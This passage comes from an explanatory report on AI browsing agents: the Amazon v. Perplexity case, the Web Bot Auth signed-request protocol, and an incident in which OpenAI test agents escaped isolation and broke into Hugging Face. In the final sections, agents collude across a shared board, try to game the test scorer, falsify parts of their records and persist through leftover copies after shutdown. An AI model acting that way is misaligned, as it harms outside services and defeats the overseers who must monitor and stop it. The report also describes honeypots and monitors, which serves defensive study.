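Amazon also disputed the claim that only the customer visits. In December 2025 it argued that even if the traffic passes through the customer's computer, the agent on Perplexity's system does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). This argument is most persuasive when the customer types "buy more coffee" and leaves the computer, because Perplexity's model then picks the brand, size and seller, while the customer's laptop mostly passes messages along.

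The argument about customer experience is weaker. Kaba complained that Comet does not offer to add a product to an existing delivery and may miss the best price. These may be real shortcomings, but customers choose to use Comet, and those who dislike the results can go back to shopping by hand.

### The user's tool

Perplexity told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person visiting the same shop in a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The customer's password stays on the customer's device. In its blog post, Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising, which brought in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An agent can ignore a sponsored product that a person would have to scroll past.

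The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity together with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) gives much the same technical account that the court later accepted. They mainly worried that if a website's objection could make a browser's maker liable for hacking, websites could also forbid password managers or screen readers. In 2020, Facebook had threatened to use anti-hacking laws against the small company behind Friendly, a browser that changed how Facebook appeared to its users. The brief cites Southwest Airlines and Ryanair among the companies that have tried to use the CFAA against comparison-shopping tools.

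EFF also argued that most of Amazon's pages are public, and that nobody needs authorisation to read a public page. The Ninth Circuit had said the same about public LinkedIn profiles in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. This argument would protect an agent that compares prices, even if the customer is logged in. It would give less protection to an agent that places an order, because the order goes through the customer's account and Chesney's injunction covered only the password-protected parts of the site.

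The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, extends the discussion to journalists and researchers, many of whom study platforms with tools that work through volunteers' browsers. The Markup, a news organisation, for instance, built a browser that let people share what Facebook and YouTube were showing them. If ignoring a platform's letter made such a tool illegal, platforms could choose who investigates them. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had stalled, changed direction or ended. Many of those interviewed feared that X would sue.

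These are good reasons not to treat something as a crime just because a company disapproves of it. They are less useful for deciding whether a shop should know that software is placing an order, because the shop could have a right to know even if it has no right to accuse the software's maker of hacking.

### Should an agent have to announce itself?

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity should have identified Comet. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon argues in its complaint that Comet used the Chrome name as a disguise.

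The name Chrome in a browser's header is, on its own, poor evidence of a disguise. Chrome's own header also contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, because websites have long looked for particular names and given other browsers a worse version of the page. According to Educated Guesswork, every new browser has to worry about this, and many imitate an established one. OpenAI's Atlas also called itself Chrome, although Amazon claimed that other browsers with agents use names of their own.

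Perplexity could have kept the Chrome name for compatibility and still told Amazon in some other way when the assistant was acting. Amazon asked for this kind of disclosure for months and says it never got a legitimate reason for the refusal.

The better reason for refusing to identify Comet is that Amazon might use the information to block agents for commercial reasons. Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify Comet and respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its shop. If Perplexity did both, Amazon could turn away an agent that skips its ads or finds the same kettle cheaper elsewhere, and admit one whose developer had agreed to share revenue. Requiring agents to identify themselves would in practice let every shop reject the software its customers choose.

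But when agents don't identify themselves, this also creates a problem for people who don't use agents, because a shop may record how everyone types and clicks to work out which visitors are agents. Much of this recording would be unnecessary for honest agents if they identified themselves, though a thief's agent would be unlikely to do so.

A narrower duty to identify agents could address much of both sides' concern. An agent might have to identify itself only when it pays or changes something in an account, and the shop might be allowed to refuse it only for reasons such as fraud or a known security flaw. Agents could still compare prices anonymously, and a shop could still ask a customer to confirm a purchase. The limit on refusals would be hard to enforce, because a shop that wanted to exclude a rival's agent could call almost anything a security risk. Signed requests can partly solve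 the separate technical problem of proving an agent's identity.

### What a website may still do

The court considered two statutes, and Wilson Sonsini lists several claims that remain open, including interference with property or contracts and violating the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

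The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve Comet. A website may still put up technical blocks, but it probably can no longer use anti-hacking laws to enforce them against agents like Comet. Under Chesney's reading, a developer that carried on after a block and a warning letter could be liable for damages. Now a block's effectiveness depends on how well Amazon can detect Comet, and Amazon may have to recognise it again after every update that gets past a block.

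Amazon can also set rules for its customers, since the court said in a footnote that its decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has had a similar rule for its merchants since March 2026, requiring their automated software to identify itself. But the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks what happens to users if Perplexity is not responsible. They could face claims themselves for visiting a shop in a way its terms forbid, and few people read those terms.

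A shop that objects to a customer's agent placing an order is more likely to cancel the order or suspend the account than to sue the customer. To do either, it needs evidence that an agent was acting during that visit. With Comet, that evidence will mostly be behaviour on the page, and because agents are rare, even a fairly accurate detector may flag more people than agents. A limit that applies to every account avoids this problem because the shop doesn't have to tell agents from people.

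Suing the developer may still make sense when the harm is large. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets and, as he understands it, continued to help them use it. An airline might bring a similar claim against a company that builds agents for touts. Its own records could show hundreds of unpaid reservations, but not whether the company's servers or the touts chose the flights, which a court may want to know after the Perplexity ruling. The airline would have to get that information from the company, most likely by suing first.

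## Agents that identify themselves: signed web requests

An airline must identify an agent's operator before it can complain to them, and the name in a request's header proves very little. Gary Illyes of Google says it takes 30 seconds to impersonate Googlebot, the company's search crawler (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). Network addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud servers whose addresses pass from one customer to another. The Web Bot Auth protocol lets an agent prove where it comes from by adding a digital signature to each request.

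### One signed request

Suppose a cloud agent asks the airline's website for fares to Lisbon. Its operator has already created a matching pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on its domain. The agent adds three headers to the request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the domain where the airline can find the public key.

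The protocol's current draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, requires the signed text to include at least these details:

| Detail | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The website's domain, or the full address of the page | Stops anyone from reusing the signature on another website |
| The domain with the operator's key | Tells the website where to look |
| Time created and time of expiry | Limits how long the signature works |
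| Key identifier | Selects one of the operator's keys |
| The tag `web-bot-auth` | Separates these signatures from those made for other purposes |

OpenAI's agent has used a signature method called Ed25519, according to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. The private key is a large number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aB*, where *B* is a fixed point that everyone uses. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *a* from *A* on today's computers. To sign a text *M*:

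1. The agent picks a secret number *r*, which it never uses for another text, and computes the point *R* = *rB*.
2. It computes *h*, a hash of *R*, *A* and *M*.
3. It computes *s* = *r* + *ha* (keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large prime) and sends *R* and *s* as the signature.
4. The airline computes *h* for itself and checks that *sB* = *R* + *hA*.

The two sides match because *sB* = *rB* + *haB*. If someone changes the expiry time, the airline computes a different *h* and the check fails. A forger would need to know *a* to produce a new *s* that passes.

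The airline can keep a copy of the public key for later visits, or leave the whole check to a company such as Cloudflare.

### What the minimum leaves open

A signature that covers only the airline's domain works for any page there. Until it expires, anyone who obtains the fare request could attach its signature to a different request, such as one that reserves seats. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page's path and a digest of the form's contents. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but an airline would have good reason to want it for bookings.

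The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The OpenAI request in Castle's example was valid for one hour. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote in October 2025 that he and a colleague feared the method might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection, so that a copied signature would fail on any other.

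A stolen private key is more serious, because the draft provides no way to revoke it. The operator can remove the matching public key from its domain, but a website that has stored a copy may keep accepting it until the copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

### A standard in progress

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing parts of web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published the method as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Cloudflare proposed using it for bots in May 2025, and the IETF set up a working group that October. Under its charter, the group was due to submit a specification for approval in April 2026 (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025).

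The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September 2026, so Web Bot Auth is still a draft in late 2026, although large companies already use it.

The delay was partly due to a dispute about whether the web needed it. At the group's meeting in November 2025, several participants asked what problem the signatures were supposed to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that question, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Alissa Cooper asked whether website operators care about a bot's identity or only use it to predict how the bot will behave. For the airline, identity matters mainly when something goes wrong and it needs someone to contact.

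### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those details, and it links the request to the domain that publishes the public key. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a respectable-sounding domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures.

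The airline also cannot learn whose instructions the agent is following. The charter excludes identifying the end user, and according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), servers see intermediaries that hide the user. If a malicious page has taken over the agent through prompt injection, the agent will sign its requests as before.

A missing signature proves even less. According to Meunier and Major, a website can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is automated, human or trying to evade anything. Nearly all human visitors send unsigned requests, and so does every agent whose operator hasn't adopted the protocol.

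Signatures therefore work better for admitting agents than for banning them. If the airline blocks an operator's domain, the operator can register another or stop signing. The draft includes nothing to prevent this, because it is meant to help honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

### Why it suits cloud agents

A cloud agent sends its requests from computers that its operator controls, so the operator can keep the private key there. An agent on a customer's laptop has no equally safe place for it. If every copy of a browser contained the same key, a ticket tout could install the browser, extract the key and sign requests from his own bots.

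Giving each customer a separate key would limit the damage from a theft, but it would also let websites recognise that customer everywhere. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a person for this reason. A developer could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request for the laptop, but this would add some delay and show the developer every address the agent visits. The developer would also need to make sure that each request for a signature came from its own agent and not from another program on the laptop.

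Signing is also harder for an extension such as Claude for Chrome, because the customer and the agent take turns in the same browser. The extension would have to sign only the agent's requests, and many of the agent's clicks produce no request to sign.

Web Bot Auth is thus easiest to use for the agents that the Inria researchers could already identify from connection data. It adds a reliable name, which is useful, but does little to help websites identify the agents that are hardest to detect.

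### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an independent survey of 30 agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used Chrome-like names and connected from household or local addresses, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

More companies have since started signing their agents' requests. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which browses the web for users, but calls this experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Amazon signs traffic from AgentCore, a service that rents cloud browsers to developers. Rijo reports that Amazon so far uses one key for the whole service and plans to give customers separate keys. Until then, an airline can't use the signature to tell an abusive AgentCore customer from the others.

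*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed the change, saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests and concluded that websites still need fingerprinting. DataDome sells fingerprinting, but his conclusion follows from what he saw. Muse is one of the busiest browsing agents, so signing all its requests would noticeably increase the share of agent requests that are signed.

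Cloudflare verifies signatures across its network, and DataDome has added support for Meta's. Raman, in *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work*, reports that Amazon developed AgentCore's signing with Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security. Signing appeals to agents' operators because websites may let a signed agent through without a CAPTCHA. Raman's company, Anchor Browser, sells browsers for agents, and he writes that other makers still disguise theirs and route them through household IP addresses. These announcements don't show how many websites treat a signed agent better than an unsigned one.

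### The list of trusted agents

After verifying a domain, a website still has to decide whether to trust it, and few airlines will want to assess hundreds of agent makers. Cloudflare keeps a list for its customers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category called signed agents, for agents that act for end users rather than for a single company.

This gives Cloudflare a lot of influence. It employs one of the draft's two authors, checks the signatures and decides which agents go on the list. Agent Community, a website about agents, objects that the design makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". It notes that to get onto the list, agents must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policies and have enough traffic. A new agent may not get enough traffic until websites admit it.

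The protocol doesn't require a central list. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes registries as simple text files that list the addresses of agents' keys, and a website can combine several of them. An association of airlines could publish its own. But most website owners will probably keep whatever list their security company supplies, so an open format may leave most of the influence with those companies.

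At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor warned that the protocol could give well-resourced providers preferential access to websites. He imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, checking which prices an anonymous customer would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it special prices.

Since signing is voluntary, Consumer Reports could leave its requests unsigned. Gillmor's objection becomes much stronger if websites start refusing unsigned agents, because a small organisation would then have to choose between being recognised and being blocked. The same question about compulsory disclosure came up in the Perplexity case.

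### Anonymous credentials

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that would let an agent prove it is trustworthy without naming its operator. An organisation called an anchor checks that the operator meets a published policy, such as being a registered company, and then issues the agent a signed endorsement.

On its first visit to the airline, the agent gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement, without revealing which one. The proof includes a code that stays the same for a given endorsement, airline and period, so the agent can't register twice to double its allowance. The airline then issues a credential with a usage limit. On later visits the airline can enforce the limit, but it can't tell which of the anchor's agents it is dealing with or link one visit to another.

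The airline could therefore cap the searches each agent makes, but it could not favour OpenAI's agent over a smaller rival's from the same anchor. It could no longer block a particular operator or review that operator's conduct over time. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some abuse, such as trying out stolen passwords, would be harder to notice. They also warn that their draft has not yet had much security analysis.

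The working group gave both proposals 40 minutes at its July 2026 meeting, according to an agenda from the IETF (2026). The anonymous version seems better for reading public fares, where the airline usually only needs to limit the volume of requests. A named operator is more useful for a booking, which involves payment and may require somebody to answer for a mistake.

### From a signature to a responsible party

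Researchers in AI governance were asking for agent identifiers before Web Bot Auth existed. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues examined identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where and by whom agents are used. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. They compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as its model. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information such as safety certifications. Investigators would know where to start after an incident, and someone who noticed a malfunction would know whom to ask to shut the system down.

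A signature from an agent's operator identifies the operator, but not which customer is using the agent. Suppose 200 customers use the same cloud agent on an airline's website, and one of them reserves 60 seats without paying. The signature is the same for all 200. If each session also had its own ID, the airline could stop that session and send the ID to the operator, which could find the account without telling the airline the customer's name.

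Some of the missing information may come from a "Signature Agent Card", a file that an operator would publish with its keys. In the IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), the card includes the agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Operators fill in these details themselves, so they are only promises, which the airline can later compare with what the agent does.

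An incident record would be harder to add. The working group's charter rules out tracking or assigning reputation, and Meunier and Major's protocol has no way for one website to share its opinion of an agent with other websites. Some other body would have to collect reports and let operators dispute them, since a shop might report a price-comparison agent just to get rid of it.

IDs can also expose users. If a customer's agent had the same ID on every website, companies could combine their records of that customer's visits. A new ID for each session avoids this, as long as the operator doesn't reveal which account each ID belongs to. People who run their own agents have less protection, because a personal domain identifies them at every signed visit. In the draft's example, a user called Alice has an agent that signs from a domain containing her name.

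Card companies are trying to establish what the customer agreed to. They are well placed to do so because they already connect the cardholder, the bank and the shop, and have procedures for disputed charges. According to Rijo's explainer, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on the same signatures in October 2025. The first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands has since gone through Agent Pay. But these schemes cover only purchases, so they would not help with unpaid reservations or copied fares.

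*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, combines these ideas in three checks on any important request. The service verifies the operator's signature, confirms that the customer's permission covers this exact action, and applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. It then sends the customer a receipt. Loosemore expects some agents to arrive in a customer's ordinary browser with no evidence of who they are, and relies on the service's own limits to keep those agents' requests safe.

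### Signatures and behaviour together

Meunier and Major advise websites to distinguish a signature that fails the check from one they can't check, for instance because the operator's key file is temporarily offline. An airline could combine this advice with behavioural monitoring as follows:

| Result | What the airline could do |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from a known operator | Admit the agent, apply that operator's limits and compare its behaviour with its card |
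| Valid signature from an unknown operator | Treat it like any new visitor, and keep a record under its domain |
| Signature the airline can't check | Fall back on other evidence and try again later |
| Signature that fails the check | Ignore the claimed identity and look more closely |
| No signature | Assume nothing, and rely on general limits and behaviour |

Websites still need to monitor agents whose signatures are valid. If an agent whose card describes a shopping assistant requests 5,000 fares from an airline in an hour, its operator may have lied about its purpose, someone may have stolen its key, or a customer may be misusing it. The airline can't tell which from the requests alone, so it would have to ask the operator.

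Signed visits could also ease the shortage of visitors known to be agents, one of the main weaknesses of behavioural detection. The airline could run its detector on signed visits without giving it the signatures or other connection data. If the detector flagged 190 of 200, its recall for these agents on the airline's own booking form would be 95%. Its recall for unsigned agents would probably be lower, since operators that sign have little reason to imitate people.

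Operators would stop signing requests if identifying their agents mainly made the agents easier to block, as it probably did for Manus in the UC Davis experiment.

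## Hostile agents: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Signed requests help a website when an agent's operator wants to be identified. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that the agents were its own.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. According to its technical report, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and guessed that Hugging Face held material that would help them cheat. They were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July.

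The evidence was in server logs and security records. Typing rhythms and pointer movements played no part, because the agents sent commands and data straight to Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face didn't need to determine whether the intruders were human, since nobody had permission to do what they were doing.

### Who noticed what, and when

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | – | An alert shows agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff let the test continue. |
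| 5 July | – | After an internal server fails, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | – | Security tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in. Staff cut off their access on 13 July. | Nobody connects the agents with Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Discloses the break-in without knowing who did it. | – |
| 17 July | – | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data. |
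| 19 July | – | An alert shows unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 July | Compares evidence with OpenAI. | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. |
| 21 July | – | Discloses that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI had the first warnings, but Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) makes this slightly unclear by crediting its own security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by then.

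Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model separates real signals from everyday noise in security records. The system flagged the break-in only because several weak signals occurred together. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writes for the training organisation SANS that each probe fell below the level at which staff would investigate.

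Even then, the alert did not get the attention it needed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, attributes this to a failure to connect the signals. Cato Networks (2026), a security vendor, concludes from the same timeline that the system did connect them. Both agree that the alert's priority was too low. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

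The date of detection is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it was detected on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Perhaps the software raised an alert on Saturday and people acted on it on Monday, but neither account confirms this.

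### Reading the logs afterwards

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the account's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. By noze's breakdown, 7,677 of these actions, or 44%, occurred on 11 July.

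That count overstates what a service can learn from its own records. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. It rebuilt the agents' actions from those logs and matched them with its own records. An airline whose website was attacked could not normally expect to get the attacker's logs.

Hugging Face's own logs were also hard to read, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the passwords, keys and other secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding. Failed attempts also hid the successful ones. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agent kept trying new paths.

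Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. This let it finish in hours work that would usually take days, and avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

Lee reports that the records contained agents' monologues, along with test code that looked just like rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). Hugging Face couldn't reliably tell the test code from real rootkits and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The monologues presumably made it easier to recognize that a language model was involved, but Hugging Face couldn't tell from them whose model it was.

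### How the trail led to OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it said it did not know which model had carried it out. Behavioural fingerprints of the kind tested in Oxford would have helped little, because most of the break-in was the work of an unreleased prototype, and no outsider could have trained a classifier on its behaviour. Signed requests would have helped little either, since the agents used other people's credentials and another company's machine.

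The connection emerged while OpenAI was investigating its own alert. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

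Hugging Face's own evidence therefore contained a clue pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI's report doesn't establish when Hugging Face found the server name or whether anyone there recognised it. The name was strong evidence when combined with the matching credentials and storage account, but on its own such a name can mean little to an outsider, and an intruder could plant one to mislead investigators.

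OpenAI's response to its own earlier alerts is harder to excuse. By 5 July its staff had found that agents had administrator-level control of an internal server, a much clearer sign of trouble than any one probe at Hugging Face. They took the server offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not then understand that the agents had been passing messages to each other. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams calls the failure to add monitoring at that point "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

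Both companies had alerts before the worst of the damage, but people or software at each company underrated them. More recording would not necessarily have helped.

### What only the developer's records showed

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

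They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. Hugging Face had noticed that the attack came from a swarm of short-lived machines, but in its summary of 27 July it still called the attacker "the agent". Hundreds of agents that share tools and stolen credentials can look much like one very active intruder from outside.

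In their transcripts, the agents seemed to be mainly after information on how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. Hugging Face had instead inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, a reasonable guess because the only customer content it had opened was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

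The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out how OpenAI detected and handled the incident. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. The removals are not marked, but the researchers state that they did not affect the conclusions. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the large volume of text, and they say those agents were often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates, though better than any Hugging Face could have produced.

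Agents can also tamper with a developer's records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the record, usually to try to deceive the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its own monitors read. Still, the risk of tampering is a good reason to want a second record from the service the agent visited, as long as the agent hasn't broken into the service's logs too.

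### Traps that tell agents from scripts

A service can also plant decoys, such as a fake staff password on an airline's server. The password has no legitimate use, so anyone who tries it is almost certainly an intruder. This largely avoids the problem of rare agents, because ordinary passengers never encounter the decoy. Lee recommends decoys for this reason and because agents have trouble telling real credentials from fake ones. In a debrief on the break-in, SANS adds that a fast, indiscriminate agent will set off traps that a careful person would avoid.

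A trap like this reveals an intruder but not what kind. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has tried to identify the kind as well. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov describe a server that they put on the internet that year and made to look easy to break into. The text it displays to anyone who connects includes instructions to do something that no ordinary attack would involve.

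A conventional attack script does not understand the instructions in the text and carries on, but a language model may follow them. A curious person might too, so the researchers also measured how quickly the answer came, since a person needs time to read and type. A visitor that follows the instructions faster than a person could is probably an agent.

In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential agents. Both figures count attempts, and one attacker can make thousands, so their ratio of about one in a million is not the share of attackers that were agents. The figures also date from early 2025, well before the models that broke into Hugging Face existed, so they are weak evidence of how common hostile agents are in late 2026.

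The method may catch a smaller share of agents as models improve. It depends on the agent obeying a stranger's instructions, and Dziemian and colleagues found that some models already rarely do. An agent that thinks for half a minute before each command would also look human on the speed test. A fake password works whether or not the intruder obeys instructions, and however slowly it acts.

The agents in July were unusually easy to notice because they were noisy and repetitive. SANS points out that nobody had told them to be quiet. An attacker who ordered agents to work slowly and avoid anything suspicious would leave fewer signals to connect.

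### What agent-side controls could have done

The main agent-side controls differ from service-side monitoring in what they can observe and in when they can step in:

| Control | What it sees | Whom it protects | When it can act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approval of sensitive actions | The proposed action, which the user can compare with the request | Mainly the user | Before the action | The user approves without reading, or there is no user |
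| Restricted permissions | Whether an action is within set limits | The user and outside services | Before the action | The limits are too loose, or the agent finds a way round them |
| Developer's monitoring of reasoning and actions | Reasoning, commands and results across many sessions | Anyone the agent could harm | During the task or afterwards | Nobody turns it on, or staff underrate an alert |
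| Shutdown | Nothing, so it relies on other controls | Anyone the agent could still harm | Once someone decides to use it | It comes late or misses a copy of the model |
| Service-side monitoring | What reaches the service | The service and its customers | From the first request | Each signal looks harmless, and a block stops the agent at one service only |

The agents in July couldn't ask for user approval, because they were taking a test and had no user. As a substitute for user approval, OpenAI's coding product has a second model review risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the July transcripts, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems during the test by more than 99%.

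These results are encouraging for people who use OpenAI's products, but they are preliminary and come from the company whose safeguards are in question. They also show how much depends on a developer's choices. OpenAI had left the safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and Hugging Face had no say in that decision and no way of knowing about it.

Restricted permissions were the main protection that remained, and they failed. The transcripts would have shown the attack developing, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

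Some security specialists conclude from the break-in that defenders should look inside the agent. Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model* quotes Gadi Evron, an adviser to the Cloud Security Alliance, who wants controls within agents that watch their actions and decisions "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing". He is right that looking inside the agent reveals more, as the 1,300 transcripts show. But the company that had this inside view didn't notice the break-in, which was stopped by the company that had the external telemetry. Evron's approach would also do nothing about agents whose operators don't want to control them.

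Hugging Face could not stop the agents anywhere else. During the incident, they also used accounts on four other services, one as a relay and one to store data. On the storage service, the agents' activity would have looked like that of a user with valid credentials, and the relay application did not require a login. OpenAI could connect these visits because it had the agents' records, and it has been notifying the services.

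Six days after Hugging Face cut off access, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of OpenAI's systems. Only OpenAI could end this, and it stopped the test on 20 July. It reported that the model family was shut down by 23 July, then found and shut down one more copy on 29 July. Even a developer trying to stop its own model may need more than a week to find every copy. According to Lee, the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorized in advance to shut it down.

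### Passing on the evidence

The service sees the damage and the developer can stop the agent, so they need a way to contact each other. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face made contact partly by luck, because OpenAI found the credentials and Hugging Face had published an account of its break-in four days earlier.

A website usually reaches an agent's operator through an abuse contact. The organisations that allocate internet addresses publish one for most networks, and many companies, including Hugging Face, have a separate contact for security reports. An abuse contact works when the request comes from the operator's own network. In this break-in, it would have led to the company hosting the machine that the agents had taken over, which would then have had to trace them further.

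Hugging Face also went to the police. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, someone had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. A police report can start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prompt a developer to search its logs.

A more direct method would be to send the large developers a hash of each stolen credential, which would let them search for matches without learning any credential they did not already have. If Hugging Face had done this on 13 July, OpenAI could perhaps have found the agents a week earlier. Like the planted content that Chocron and colleagues propose, this would not work for a model running on an attacker's own computers. Developers would also need some protection from false reports by competitors.

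Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly direct reports to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Act also provides for reports from members of the public, and a service could use this option. But its definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it is doubtful whether a break-in that hurt nobody qualifies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither law sets up a way for a website to alert a developer.

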